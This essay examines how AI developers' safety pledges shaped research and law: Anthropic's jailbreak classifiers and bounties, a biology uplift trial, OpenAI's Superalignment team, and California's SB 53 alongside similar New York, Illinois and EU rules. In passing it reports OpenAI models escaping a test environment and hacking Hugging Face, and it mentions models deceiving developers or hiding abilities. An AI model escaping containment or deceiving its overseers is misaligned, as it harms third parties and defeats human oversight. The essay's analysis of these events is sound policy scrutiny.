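Anthropic tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. An academic group could have published the results and stopped there, but Anthropic had promised to protect a commercial product, so it needed something more practical.

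In a test with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks, the improved version cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, which was not a statistically significant increase in a sample of 5,000, and raised the amount of computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

In February 2025, Anthropic put the filters online for a week and invited the public to break them. The filters held for five days, but by the end four of the 339 participants had got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The conditions favoured the attackers. Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week, and participants could find out at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a real weapon would have to try the instructions. The filters seem to make an attack take much more work, but they don't make it impossible.

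Three months later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Its safeguards closely followed a plan Anthropic had published in October 2024, with access controls, live classifiers, slower checks afterwards and quick repairs. The plan addressed CBRN weapons in general, but the classifiers initially covered only biological ones.

The security part of the standard led to more than 100 controls, many of them ordinary good practice. A more unusual one limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold Anthropic's model weights, because a large model's weights take up so much space that a thief needs time to copy them. To set this limit, staff had to find out where the company's data was going, which Anthropic says also made it better at detecting intruders.

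Research on the filters continued after Anthropic met the standard. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that reads each answer together with the question. A lightweight check screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a check that uses more computing power. The new system flags 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the older one. It also needs a fortieth of the computing power of the team's first design for reading questions and answers together.

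Anthropic says some other companies have built similar classifiers against biological weapons, and it counts this as a success for the RSP. It's hard to tell whether those companies were following the promise or just copying a safeguard that worked, since any developer would want to avoid news reports that its product had helped a terrorist.

### When a test can't give an answer

Testing models turned out to be harder than safeguarding them. The first version of the RSP required Anthropic to evaluate its models every three months. In 2024 the company finished one round three days late and said that the extra time had produced better tests. It then extended the interval to six months. Anthropic also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step. Leaving out these techniques can make a model look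 safer than it is.

When Anthropic launched Opus 4, it didn't know whether the model had crossed the threshold. But the RSP required stronger safeguards unless the company could show that a model was well short of the threshold. Anthropic had shown this for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but couldn't for Opus 4. This was a good rule, because otherwise a company could escape its promise by testing badly.

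By February 2026 Anthropic was describing a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either, because the quick tests mostly measure knowledge, and growing a virus takes practical skill.

In an essay published by METR (2026), a researcher who had worked on a large laboratory trial explains how written biology tests lost their value as evidence of safety. While models did worse than experts on these tests, a developer could use a low score to help rule out serious danger. That argument stopped working in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialties.

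*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI also raised beginners' accuracy on computer-based tests from about 5% to over 17%. Finding out whether that advantage carries over to real cells and chemicals required testing beginners in a laboratory.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run in the summer of 2025. This is probably the "extensive wet-lab trial" that Anthropic said it had supported, since Anthropic employees helped with it and the Frontier Model Forum, to which Anthropic belongs, paid for part of it.

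The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers. The participants worked alone on five tasks, which ranged from measuring small amounts of liquid to producing a harmless virus, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training but no instructions for the experiments. The people who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI.

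The study mainly measured how many participants completed three core tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 AI users did (5.2%), compared with five of the other 76 participants (6.6%), a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. The AI users did better on four of the five tasks. Their clearest lead was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the others, but even this gap narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. They also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

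Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes some reduction in success, no difference (a value of 1), and a substantial increase.

This is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence against a moderate effect. The researchers had expected about 19% of participants to complete the core tasks without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds. The participants also may not have used the models as effectively as they could have. Among the AI users, 40% never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

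The trial was a little more informative than "ambiguous" suggests. Its outcome surprised most of the experts who had tried to predict it, and several lowered their estimates of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved noticeably closer together after the forecasters saw the results. By then they had also seen one another's forecasts, which probably explains some of the agreement.

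The timing was a bigger problem. The trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, while developers typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. According to METR, four new frontier models came out during the trial. Anthropic had also released Opus 4.6 by the time the paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session.

Money was less of an obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a well-known set of biology tests for AI. The METR essay proposes running about two trials a year and using them to learn how far to trust the quick tests in between. This would work only for models whose developers can add safeguards after release, which excludes models whose weights anyone can download. The essay also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them,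 as Anthropic did with ASL-3.

Anthropic's threshold was about people with a basic scientific education, and the trial recruited similar people. The essay points out that AI might also help teams of experts develop new weapons, but that this would be much harder to study. Experts are harder to recruit than students, and it's less clear what would count as success. A promise about novices is therefore more likely to produce an answer than a promise about experts, even though experts might do far more damage.

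### Progress on the Roadmap

Since February 2026, Anthropic has relied less on thresholds and more on dated goals. Anthropic (2026) says in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that many of these goals need cooperation between departments, which it hopes to encourage by announcing them. It also says it will try not to weaken goals just because it can't meet them. Mowshowitz was unimpressed by "public goals" that are not commitments, and wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that "we need new words for things".

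Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) gives the original wording of the goals it has completed or changed, and in most cases how confident the company was of meeting them:

| Goal set in February 2026 | Due | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three ambitious security projects | April 1 | High | Two under way by April 2 |
| Write an internal report on keeping customer data | April 1 | High | Finished March 29 |
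| Publish proposals for policymakers | July 1 | Not given | Complete by July 8 |
| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its constitution | October 1 | Moderate to high | Partly achieved, then retired |
| Find jailbreaks as well as outsiders do | January 1, 2027 | Moderate | Achieved October 6 |

Anthropic was most confident about starting projects and writing a report, which are hard to fail at. The jailbreak goal, however, required solving a research problem. Anthropic's automated system took only 24 to 48 hours to match or beat what outsiders had found over weeks or months. Anthropic judged its own success, but it had described the comparison in advance.

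One of the two security projects was a small-scale version of how the company would operate under extreme security, with computers cut off from outside networks. In May, staff doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within the next year or two. They finished the first phase anyway, and by October the company was planning to run some of its models in isolated environments. The public goal may have kept the project going despite these doubts until it proved useful. Staff did leave out most of the physical security work. The other project produced a prototype that checks whether an output came from a particular set of weights, which could reveal tampering.

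The constitution goal was the only one specifically about alignment, and no dated goal has replaced it. The goals still open in late October covered security, investigating attacks, keeping records of AI development, and policy. Yet the Roadmap says that AI might fully automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and that the company expects to be conducting systematic alignment audits by then. Anthropic says it is still considering which alignment goals work best. That's understandable, because it is much easier to set a deadline for building a prototype than for determining whether a model can be trusted.

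### Superalignment

OpenAI had tried to set a deadline for that question in 2023. Its Superalignment plan was to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use huge amounts of computing power to have it work on aligning smarter systems. Before anyone could rely on the system, OpenAI needed a way to train it on tasks too difficult for people to judge, as well as automated searches for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. Finally, the team would train misaligned models on purpose and test whether its methods caught them.

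Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led the team. Its best-known result came out in December 2023. People may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves, but no such systems existed in 2023, so the researchers had a weaker model stand in for the human and supervise a stronger one. If the stronger model outperforms its teacher, human supervision may also work better than expected. They called this weak-to-strong generalisation. DailyAI reported that the researchers suggested working in stages, in which people align a slightly superhuman model, use it to align a smarter one, and so on. OpenAI also offered $10 million in grants to outsiders who wanted to help.

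It was an ingenious way to study a future problem with existing models, but a small model's mistakes may be quite different from a person's. An error early in the chain could also carry through to every later model.

Meanwhile, the team struggled to get chips. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests, even for spare capacity between the quarterly budgets. Five people told Kahn that the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever lost influence once Altman returned. Another person said that the team had been short of computing power from the start.

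Nobody had settled how to count the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20% each year for four years, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. At 5% a year, the team should have received about 4% in its ten months. The New Yorker later reported that it got 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. If both percentages refer to the same total, the team got well below an even share, but OpenAI could still have claimed to be on schedule, with most of the 20% due in the fourth year. If a developer can leave most of the promised spending to the end, it is nearly impossible to show before then that the promise is being broken.

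Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 before its fourth year. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said that safety work had to keep improving. Kahn describes their plan as putting much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future models safe.

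According to Holmes in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, OpenAI said it had moved the remaining researchers into its wider research division. A reasonable argument for the move is that safety researchers who work beside the people building a model can influence it earlier. But the move also made the original pledge harder to check, because there was no longer a team whose share anyone could measure.

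Sutskever founded a company called Safe Superintelligence, as digidai (2026) recounts in *OpenAI 2024-2025*. Leike, who had led a programme on superintelligence, went to Anthropic. Leike's work there has included helping to develop a safeguard for current products, the improved classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

Work on the team's questions has also continued. Anthropic now deliberately trains misaligned models to test its methods, as the Superalignment plan proposed. It has also had Claude work on its own to improve other models' scores on tests of ten kinds of alignment failure, and Claude improved the scores on all ten without making the models less capable. This is a limited version of the automated alignment researcher that OpenAI planned. A better test score doesn't prove that the underlying fault is gone, and OpenAI's plan was meant for systems much smarter than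 people, for which the tests themselves would be in doubt.

### The next deadlines

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set another scientific target in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He aimed for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that all its recent system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, included evidence from interpretability. The alignment goal it retired that month had included using interpretability to find things that behavioural tests missed. The company had only moderate confidence in this part of the goal and warned that the work might not be finished before a model's release.

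Using a method on every new model is progress, but Amodei promised a method that finds most problems, which is much stronger. To know whether a method does that, researchers need to know how many problems there are. They can plant a flaw in a model and ask colleagues to find it, but planted flaws may be easier to detect than ones that arise by accident. The deadline is also a bit loose, because "by 2027" could mean the start of the year or the end.

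In October 2025 OpenAI said it aimed to build an automated AI researcher at roughly the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a full researcher by March 2028. This revived the central idea of Superalignment, but the automated researcher proposed in 2023 was supposed to work on alignment, whereas one that can do AI research in general can also help build more capable models. If OpenAI meets the 2028 target, it could make the alignment problem more urgent without having solved it. The 2026 date has passed, but "intern" is vague enough that people could disagree about whether OpenAI met it.

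### Would the work have happened anyway?

Any account of how the promises affected research is partly guesswork, because we can't know what would have happened without them. For the filters, there is decent evidence that the promise made a difference. When Anthropic announced the filters, it said it hoped they would let it release models that had crossed the RSP's threshold. Karnofsky's account of how the company built them also suggests that the promise mattered.

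But Anthropic had other reasons to work on the problem. Researchers had known about this kind of attack for more than ten years, and Anthropic had already developed a way to train Claude with a written constitution. Other developers built similar filters. Something like the classifiers would probably exist by now even if Anthropic had never promised anything.

The promise probably had more effect on when the filters reached customers. The February 2025 version increased the computing required by nearly a quarter, a large increase for a safeguard that most users never notice. A company that had made no promise might well have waited for a version that needed less computing. Cunningham and colleagues published one in January 2026, eight months after Anthropic activated ASL-3.

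The case that Superalignment created new research is weaker. Most of OpenAI's earlier alignment team joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The earlier team was already planning to train AI systems to do alignment research. The pledge added a deadline, a famous scientist, new recruits and grants to an existing programme. It was also supposed to add computing power, but Kahn's sources say a shortage of it held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

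The two promises differed most in what happened if the work wasn't finished. Under its own rules, Anthropic couldn't release a sufficiently dangerous model without the filters, so everyone who wanted the model released had a reason to help. OpenAI could keep launching products whether or not the Superalignment team got its chips, and any chips the team did get were unavailable to the rest of the company.

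Harsher consequences don't always produce more research. At Anthropic, the urgency faded when the next set of safeguards looked unachievable. A threshold seems to direct research best when the safeguard is difficult but possible within a year or two. That rules out problems that might take a decade, including much of alignment. Some work also needs no public promise. After finishing its report on customer data, Anthropic decided against a new dated goal because it thought its internal processes would be enough.

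### What the promises leave out

Work on a promised safeguard takes time away from other work. Anthropic deliberately limited its first ASL-3 classifiers to biological weapons. If those are the most likely way for a model to contribute to a catastrophe, that was a good use of time. But a threshold is a guess, made years in advance, about which danger will come first. Changing course is hard once a company has written that guess into policy and given hundreds of people work based on it.

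At OpenAI, safety research mostly lost out to other uses of the company's chips, so the Superalignment pledge can't be blamed for crowding out other safety work. The pledge's effect on people outside the company is harder to assess. OpenAI told machine learning experts that aligning superintelligence was "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and that they should switch to it. A student who believed this would have had little reason to study who ought to control such a system, or whether anyone should build it. OpenAI said it was also working with other experts on related social questions, but it gave that work no deadline and no share of the pledged computing power.

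A few companies can narrow a whole field through their safety promises, because they offer jobs and money, and outsiders can infer from the promises which results somebody will act on. Joly described something similar in agricultural research. A confident deadline can make this worse, because few people would start a ten-year project on a problem that the leading company expects to solve in four years.

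The best reply is that companies pay for work that no one else could do. Only a developer can test a filter on its own customers' traffic, and the novices in the laboratory trial could use models without safety classifiers only because the developers allowed it. Anthropic extended this argument when it gave up its promise to pause, saying that responsible developers who stopped would lose their ability to do safety research. The argument has some truth, but it is also very convenient for a company that wants to keep building.

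The reply justifies giving companies a large role in the experiments, but not letting them choose the questions. In the laboratory trial, developers provided models and advice, and an outside group, Active Site, ran the study. The Frontier Model Forum and another funder had seats on the advisory board but no authority over the design. Governments or universities could afford more trials at that price, including the difficult ones with expert teams, if developers gave them the same access.

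In its Roadmap, Anthropic set a goal of publishing a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments can support embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access much like an employee's. The proposal is supposed to cover who pays the evaluators, what they can see and how they stay independent. If the evaluators can also decide what to investigate, they could study dangers that no company has made a promise about.

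## How pledges became legal duties

Since January 1, 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Before then, an American developer that ignored its framework risked little more than embarrassment. SB 53 is the clearest example so far of codification, which means writing a voluntary practice into law.

In the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already "voluntarily established" published frameworks as a best practice. It added that not every developer reported consistently enough to protect the public, so reporting had to become mandatory.

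### What California gave up

California's first attempt, SB 1047, was much tougher. It would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down, and undergo third-party audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and set up a state agency to oversee developers, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)*, a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Fines could have reached 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model that cost $200 million in computing, the first fine could have been $20 million.

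Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He agreed that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do and where they are heading. He convened a group of experts, whose report in June 2025 became the basis for SB 53. The new bill relied on transparency and did not ban dangerous releases.

Legislators cut even this narrower bill substantially before passing it. In July the committee added annual outside audits to check whether developers were following their own protocols, starting in 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The audits were removed by September, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed their removal first among the changes made to satisfy the bill's opponents.

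| | Earlier in 2025 | Signed into law |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Largest fine | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| What a framework must describe | The company's procedures, "in specific detail" | How the company "approaches" ten topics |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Published | Confidential summaries for the state |
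| Loss of control that counts as an incident | Causes death, injury or financial damage | Causes death or injury |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for safety risks |

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The earlier definition of an incident would probably have covered this. Under the final definition, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so a company might not have to report a break-in that only costs another company money. It would still have to report a model that deceived its developer to get around controls, if this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

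A month later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI wanted the rules to go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026).

### SB 53 step by step

The law applies to anyone who trains a frontier model, which it defines as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. This total includes later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall only on large frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They have to do the following:

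1. Publish a framework. It must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including how it sets capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it protects model weights, and how it manages risks from using its own models internally.
2. Follow the framework. The statute's verbs are "write, implement, comply with" and publish.
3. Report on each new model by the day of its release. The report must summarise the risk assessments done under the framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card will do.
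4. Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about following the framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.
5. Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.
6. Pay a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, if the Attorney General sues and wins.

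The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. The definition excludes many harms that people worry about, such as job losses.

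A company that published a framework and then ignored it was breaking a promise to some governments under the Seoul commitments, but in California it is breaking the law, even if nobody is harmed. The good-faith exemption covers only what a company says about its conduct, so a company that sincerely misreads its own framework might escape a penalty for claiming to have followed it and still owe one for not following it.

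Enforcement is much weaker. Only the Attorney General can sue under the penalty clause, so a watchdog group or an injured customer can do no more than complain. The clause also mentions only large developers, although smaller frontier developers must also tell the truth and report incidents. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, so a public finding that it had broken a safety law might hurt it more than the fine. The total fines would depend on how a court counts violations.

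The company can also change its framework at any time, but must publish any material change and its justification within 30 days. On a plain reading, a company could relax a rule, release a model under the relaxed version, and explain the change a few weeks later.

SB 53 creates no new liability for harm that a model causes, as Kumayama, Levi and colleagues at the law firm Skadden note in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*. But a framework that a company publishes to comply with SB 53 may also fall under older statutes, such as California's False Advertising Law, so plaintiffs may be able to use it in a case under those statutes.

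### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stronger than SB 53 but ended up close to it. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk, according to Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026). It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing. The *Guide to the RAISE Act* lists maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

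Hochul signed the act on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and in March 2026 she approved a replacement based on California's text. The replacement removed the ban on risky deployment and cut the maximum fines by 90 percent. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats California's finding about voluntary frameworks almost word for word.

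New York added several requirements. A framework must describe "in detail" how a developer "handles" each topic, which is harder to satisfy with generalities than California's requirement to describe how a developer "approaches" it. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. They must also each pay a proportionate share of the running costs of a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, one of the few cases in which companies, rather than taxpayers, will pay for checks on their promises.

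The office's power to make rules may matter most. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that the agency in charge of SB 53 has no such general power, and that the New York department has been a leading regulator of cybersecurity for almost a decade. If companies submit vague frameworks, New York could issue a regulation specifying how much detail it expects, while California would probably have to amend its statute or persuade a judge.

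Illinois brought back the audits that California had dropped. From 2028, large developers there must pay for an annual independent audit, and the law sets rules on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The three laws use the same definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, and the firm thinks they are now in effect a national standard because the biggest developers operate in all three states.

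| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audits | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |

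So in December 2026, California's is the only one of the three that a state can enforce.

The EU took a different legal route with its AI Act, which puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose such a risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to meet these duties, and companies that don't sign it must meet them some other way.

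The code's Safety and Security chapter resembles the companies' own policies closely enough that METR could combine the two in a model framework for an imaginary developer, published in August 2025. The framework draws mainly on the chapter and partly on METR's study of what existing policies had in common. Unlike the American laws' definitions of catastrophic risk, the chapter includes harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere with an election. Early drafts also required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but a later draft made this optional.

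The EU's duties for these models became enforceable on August 2, 2026, according to the compliance site Tech Jack Solutions. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is up to $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

### Letting companies write the rules

The American laws let the companies decide nearly all the substance. The California committee acknowledged that SB 53 sets no specific standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

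*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warns that governments that act early may lock in bad rules, while those that wait may leave people unprotected. This is a good argument for SB 53's approach. The law lets companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own practices, but requires them to disclose evidence that lawmakers can use later. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also favors starting with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

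Anthropic's experience supports this. If a legislature had copied the sixfold safety buffer from the company's first policy into law in 2023, developers might have spent years trying to comply with a rule that nobody could apply.

A law of this kind also gives outsiders a fixed text to refer to. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish its justification for such a change, and giving a false one would be risky.

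But the design encourages companies to make vague promises. Suppose one company promises never to release a model that lies in more than half of its answers on a certain test, and another promises to take "appropriate measures" against dishonest models. Both have a framework that covers the topic, but the Attorney General can check the first promise against a number, while the second promises so little that a violation would be very hard to show.

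The first company resembles xAI, which set this limit for an honesty benchmark called MASK in August 2025, before SB 53 applied. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model made for coding. Gallagher writes for The Midas Project, which has brought the main complaints under SB 53, so this is a critic's account. Still, the critics had a case only because xAI had set a numerical limit in writing.

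Companies also decide what counts as a new model. SB 53 requires a new report when a developer substantially modifies a model, but developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide whether a change is substantial. In February 2026 Google updated a reasoning mode called Deep Think, and its score on a difficult test of abstract puzzles rose to 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told The Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

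Outside audits would solve only part of the problem, because an auditor can check whether a company followed its framework, but a company with an easy framework will pass. Gallagher would prefer something like financial accounting, where an expert body overseen by a federal regulator writes the standards, so companies don't write the rules that their auditors apply. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has instead argued that SB 53's lack of prescribed standards is a strength while the technology is changing so fast.

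Both arguments are partly right, because they concern different stages. Letting companies set their own rules makes sense while nobody knows which rules work. It becomes much harder to defend once companies have learned which practices work and are still free to skip them. Even in 2025, a legislature could have demanded more by requiring the best provisions that companies had already published.

### A second set of documents

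Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic had to decide which document would bind it under the law. It wrote a new one, the Frontier Compliance Framework, instead of using its existing RSP. Anthropic announced that the new framework would cover SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the RSP would remain its voluntary policy and might go beyond the law or differ from it.

Anthropic's compliance framework overlaps with its RSP. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. It sorts models into tiers by capability, and describes how Anthropic approaches safeguards, protects its weights and responds to incidents. According to Gallagher, the main difference is that the framework attaches no binding safeguards to the tiers. The RSP still had them at the time, so Anthropic's stricter promises were in the document it had no legal duty to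 follow.

In the same announcement, Anthropic praised the law for ensuring that companies couldn't "quietly" abandon their commitments. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, the company removed the promise to pause from its RSP. It did so openly, with a long explanation, so it technically met the standard it had praised. SB 53 wouldn't have prevented the change even if the RSP had been the legal document, because the law allows any revision that comes with a published justification.

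OpenAI made the same split in May 2026. Its Preparedness Framework remained its own approach to the most serious risks. A new document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, became its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU code. OpenAI said the new document applies relevant parts of its existing approach to specific regulatory obligations.

OpenAI's two documents differ in an interesting way. The legal one covers more subjects, because the EU code includes harmful manipulation and loss of control. But it promises less about each:

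| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach, including practices beyond the law | Baseline legal requirements |
| How it rates models | Thresholds such as "high" and "critical" | Tiers 1 to 3 for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control; none for manipulation |
| What a high rating leads to | Particular safeguards | "Appropriate" safeguards, not tied to any tier |
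| If a careless rival releases a risky model | OpenAI may adjust its requirements | No special provision |

OpenAI promises in the legal document not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. However, OpenAI decides what is acceptable and uses "holistic judgment" to determine whether a model has reached a threshold. It says only that it "may" seek advice from outside experts. Because the document already gives OpenAI this much discretion, a clause about rivals would add little.

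The companies have a reasonable defence for keeping a voluntary policy separate from their legal framework. If a law punishes every broken promise, a company that puts ambitious goals in its legal framework takes on a risk that a less ambitious rival avoids. With two documents, it can experiment in the voluntary policy while making sure it complies with the legal framework. Without this option, companies might have cut their voluntary policies down to what their lawyers were comfortable with.

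Still, this history doesn't fit well with van Lente's theory that promises become more specific as other people take them up. Three state legislatures and the EU took up the safety framework and specified which topics it must cover. But when Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the versions that would bind them, their promises about what they would do became less specific. One likely reason is that SB 53 doesn't require a company to get its framework approved.

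SB 53 may also apply in part to the voluntary policies. It bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and the ban is not expressly limited to statements in the framework the law requires. The statute also defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, whatever the company calls them, so a prosecutor could argue that the RSP and the Preparedness Framework fit the definition too. Anthropic and OpenAI would presumably reply that each had told the public which document was its legal framework and which was its voluntary policy.

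### The complaints against OpenAI

The Midas Project made its first complaint under SB 53 in February 2026, before OpenAI had a separate legal document. The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had just released. It was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under the Preparedness Framework, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The Midas Project argued that this rating required special safeguards against a model deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

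OpenAI replied that the wording of the Preparedness Framework was "ambiguous". It explained in its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that the model lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

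Outside readers, including Mowshowitz and the researcher Steven Adler, found the original wording clear. OpenAI's reading may have been sincere, but it announced the clarification in the report on the same model whose compliance was in question. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A company only has to adopt a plan of its choice, which it can change when it likes, and be honest about following it.

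A representative of the California Attorney General told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

The second complaint, in September, concerned the new legal document. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year, according to Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The argument goes like this:

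1. OpenAI named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, so it has to follow it.
2. In that document, OpenAI lists four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Midas Project reads it as a promise to assign every new model a tier from one to three in each.
3. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a summary of its assessments, and their results, with each new model.
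4. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the system cards has a section for any of the four categories or mentions a tier.
5. OpenAI therefore either didn't do the assessments or didn't publish the results.

OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It had tested the models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. OpenAI says that framework remains the foundation of its safety work and that the newer document explains how its practices match the legal requirements.

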